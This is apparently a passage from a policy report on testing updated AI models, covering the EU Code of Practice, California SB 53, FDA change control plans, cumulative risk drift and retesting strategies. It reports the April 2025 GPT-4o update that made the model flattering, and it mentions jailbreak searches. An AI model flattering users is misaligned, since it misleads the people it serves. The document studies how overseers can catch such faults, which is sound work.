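OpenAI then changed its review process. It committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early. The alpha phase may have the same weakness as the user trial, since people who like a flattering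 model are unlikely to complain about it.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it proactively. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is true in the sense that nobody can be sure how large a change is before testing it. But testing every change as thoroughly as a new model would be impractical, so somebody still has to decide which changes need more testing.

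### Who decides that a change is big enough

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains detailed rules for changed models. Developers who sign it agree to run light checks throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they must describe and justify in advance. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the model's "affordances", such as the tools it can use.

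They must also do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has "materially undermined" this explanation, they have to repeat the assessment and update the report, but can reuse any parts that still apply. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident, and the discovery that the old tests were inaccurate. An incident or near miss with a similar model also counts, even if the model belongs to another company.

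If a developer's own change to a model makes a new assessment necessary, the developer must finish the assessment before offering the changed model to customers. If the assessment is needed for another reason, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete it.

A developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

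A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe there is one.

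The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. A model with this status doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. The first and third conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, and a developer that tests less will know about fewer differences. The benchmarks in the second condition provide some protection, but GPT-4o's test results also looked good in April 2025.

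The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. Models released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without meeting these conditions. This exception probably matters less than it seems, because a new frontier model would rarely score as low as those models on benchmarks.

The words "reasonable", "materially", "negligible" and "minor" leave the first judgement to the developer. The AI Office gets an updated report within five business days of the company approving it, but if the company decides that no update is necessary, the office has no new document to question. Rules this flexible need officials with enough time and expertise to challenge a company's reading of them. The chairs who led the drafting backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement published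 with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules.

California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. It requires a public report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define "substantially modified" (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide which modifications are substantial. They must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

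A company could weaken this rule by setting the bar so high that few updates reach it. But the law also requires the company to follow its own framework and provides for civil penalties. A specific threshold, such as "any update that raises a risk benchmark by two points", would therefore bind the company far more than "when we judge the change to be significant". SB 53 also requires a report rather than a new test, so a developer whose framework calls for only light checks on an update could comply by summarising those checks.

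OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, in response to both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework follows the EU Code closely but is looser in several places. Under the Code, developers "will continuously" assess risk, partly through light checks at trigger points. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" conduct such checks, for example when it releases an updated model. The Code requires a new report every six months unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report.

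OpenAI also widens one of the exemptions. The Code's version applies if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, while OpenAI's requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. The April 2025 update mainly changed what GPT-4o tended to do, not what it could do, so it might have required a new report under the Code's wording but not under OpenAI's. Neither rule existed yet, though, and GPT-4o may not have been capable enough for either to cover. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of its EU framework, so the full version may be stricter.

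The same document is supposed to meet California's requirements, but it never uses the words "substantially modified". The nearest equivalent is its rule on updating reports, and OpenAI applies that rule only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Readers therefore can't tell from the document which updates OpenAI would consider substantial under California's requirements.

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says this framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further. Anthropic's proposed federal law would have developers update system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model, a phrase as vague as California's.

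Developers can write more precise rules than these. Under its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due if the model showed at least a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computation with better training methods, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Neither number was a good guide to how a model behaves, but the old rule was specific enough for an outsider to dispute whether Anthropic had followed it.

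### Agreeing on changes and tests in advance

Medical device manufacturers can settle some of these questions before they change a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI two years later.

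A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and what scores the update must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The authorised version finds 92% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. The plan lets the company retrain the software every three months on images from new types of scanner. Before each release, the company tests it on a fixed set of scans that it never uses for training. The new version must do at least as well as the authorised one on both measures, overall and for each type of scanner. If it finds 94% of bleeds overall but only 85% on one type of scanner, the company can't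 release it. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that.

Here is how a similar plan might look for Model K, the invented assistant.

| Planned change | Tests agreed beforehand | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | About 9,700 stored prompts on the new version and on the last fully tested one | The data rule out a rise in violations of half a point or more |
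| Further post-training to adjust tone | The same prompts, tests for flattery, and two days of conversation by five experts | The same limit, and no unresolved objection from an expert |
| A tool that can send messages | Ten days of outside red teaming with the tool switched on | No confirmed leak of private information |
| Any change not listed | A full round of testing | A new decision by the developer and its outside testers |

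The main advantage is that the developer makes its commitments before it has a launch date to protect. Under the second row, OpenAI could not have released the April update until somebody resolved the experts' doubts. The plan would also have required OpenAI to test the combined changes, but OpenAI did that anyway and its tests missed the problem.

This approach suits medical devices better than chatbots. The brain-scan software has one job, and its maker can measure how well it performs. People use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and a developer often can't predict what a round of post-training will do. A plan written in early 2025 might not have included a test for flattery, and without the experts' veto the update would have passed.

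The FDA must also authorise a plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the EU Code, developers also justify their trigger points in advance and list conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold, but they approve the framework themselves before sending it to the AI Office. A developer could still agree on a plan like Model K's with its outside testers, and publishing it would make it harder to ignore.

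### Ten small steps

A rule that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that builds up slowly. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the violation rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Version 0, which had a full round of testing, violates the policy in 2% of tests, and each of the next ten updates adds 0.3 points. The developer would accept all ten, though the rate would have risen to 5%.

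| Version | Violation rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.3 | 3.0 |

All ten updates pass, although the last version breaks the policy two and a half times as often as version 0. If the developer compares each update with version 0 instead, the second update exceeds the limit and triggers a full test.

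This remedy can fail if the developer accepts version 2 after the full test and makes it the new baseline. Version 4 would then trigger another full test, and so on. After ten updates the developer would have run five full tests and still reached 5%. The developer therefore also needs a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 3%, version 4 could not ship, whatever the baseline was.

Comparing the new version with an older one also makes the change easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 2.3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 29,000 prompts per version. For a rise from 2% to 5%, it needs about 460. A developer that tests every update with 1,000 prompts might find no clear difference ten times in a row, even if the rate rises from 2% to 5% over those ten updates.

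A limit in percentage points is too generous for rare harms. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that it would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of responses, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5, a rise of 40% but only 0.02 percentage points. If ten releases in a row each raised the rate by 40%, it would go from 0.05% to about 1.4%, yet each release would stay within a limit of 0.5 points. Limits for rare harms should therefore be relative, such as "no more than a quarter higher than the last fully tested version".

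Published scores show how much the choice of baseline matters. This table gives the share of unsafe answers on OpenAI's test of difficult requests about violent wrongdoing.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Change from the previous row | Change from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.9% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 6.0% | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6% | +0.6 | +4.1 |

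OpenAI judged that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to earlier ones in every category except gore. That is a fair description of the change from GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Most of the increase came in one large step, and GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 4.5%, so safety did not decline steadily. The test uses hard cases that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI ran it without the product's filters, so ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe answers. Scores in some other categories, such as hate, improved over the same period.

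The EU Code offers some protection against small changes adding up. Developers must compare a "similarly safe" model with a single reference version that has normally had a full assessment, so they can't simply call each version similar to the last. But a later version can become the new reference once it completes its own full assessment, and the Code sets no numerical limit on how much can change.

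### Keeping the old version available

A team has to be able to run both the new version and the last fully tested one to compare them. Old scores are a poor substitute because the tests change. For example, OpenAI could not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what later happened in use, because it had since significantly changed its method of simulating conversations. Published baselines can also change, because OpenAI re-scores earlier models in their latest versions.

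Saved answers are more useful than saved scores because a team can regrade them with the new grader. But they can't show how the old version would have responded to an attack invented later.

Storing an old version of a model is cheap. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It costs more to keep suitable hardware and software ready to run the model, and to protect it from theft, but the developer could load it for just a few days whenever a comparison is due. The developer should also keep the system prompt, filters, settings and test harness, because the weights alone won't reproduce the old results.

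The Code requires developers to keep certain documents, such as detailed evaluation results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Keeping a running copy of the model that long would be excessive. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the last fully tested version until a newer one has passed a full test and the outside testers have compared the two.

An old version is also useful in an emergency. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update in about a day because it still had the previous GPT-4o. If it had deleted that version, it would have had to rely on the new system prompt while it trained a replacement.

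### Light checks or full retesting

One argument for light checks is that full tests take too long to repeat for every update. A developer that ships an update every two weeks makes about 24 updates a year. If each one had a full test of 20 business days, testing would take 480 days, nearly twice the number of working days in a year. Several tests would always have to run at once, and every improvement, including repairs to safeguards, would reach users a month late.

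Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of outside testing to the size of the change. Of their three levels of access, the lowest might suit a minor update and the middle one a significant jump in capability. The highest is for very large jumps, or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge the size of the change before testing starts, and OpenAI misjudged the size of a change in April 2025.

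The case for full retesting is that light checks cover known problems, while the worst faults tend to be new ones. A rough calculation can help compare the two approaches. Suppose that 1 in 20 updates has a serious fault, that a one-day light check finds 60% of these faults, and that a full test finds 90%. Suppose also that, of the 24 updates, good triggers can pick out 6 that together contain half of the faults.

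| Policy | Days of testing per year | Serious faults missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light check on every update | 24 | 0.48 |
| Full test on the 6 riskiest, light check on the rest | 138 | 0.30 |
| Full test on every update | 480 | 0.12 |

The middle policy gets half of the benefit of testing everything fully, for a quarter of the extra work. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the triggers work. If the triggers were no better than chance, the 6 full tests would cover only a quarter of the faults, and the developer would miss 0.39 faults a year instead of 0.30.

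The middle policy seems right for most products, with two additions. The developer should fully test a few randomly chosen updates, because this is the only way to learn how many faults the light checks miss. It should also be free to ship an urgent repair first and test it properly afterwards. OpenAI could hardly have waited four weeks when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night. For faults that could cause irreversible harm, such as help with biological weapons, missing 0.30 a year would be far too many, so any update that might affect the safeguards against them should prompt a full test of those safeguards.

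Continuous automated testing makes light checks much more powerful. Software can replay stored attacks on every version within hours, compare the results with those from the last fully tested version and alert staff when they differ. It can also search for new attacks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would keep searching after launch. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round, so human testers were still needed even with a search on this scale.

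Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, covers ordinary use better than invented prompts do. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations on GPT-5.5 itself, the estimated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. But the method left out conversations with images or sound and used only data from people who had allowed it. Since it starts from what users did with the old model, it also provides little evidence about a feature that nobody has used yet.

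Automated tests therefore handle most of the repetitive part of retesting, and they can do much of the retesting that a calendar trigger would call for. People still have to decide what to measure and notice when a model feels wrong in a way no test covers. In April 2025, OpenAI could have automatically checked every answer for flattery if somebody had already written that test, but the only warning before launch came from experts who had talked to the model.
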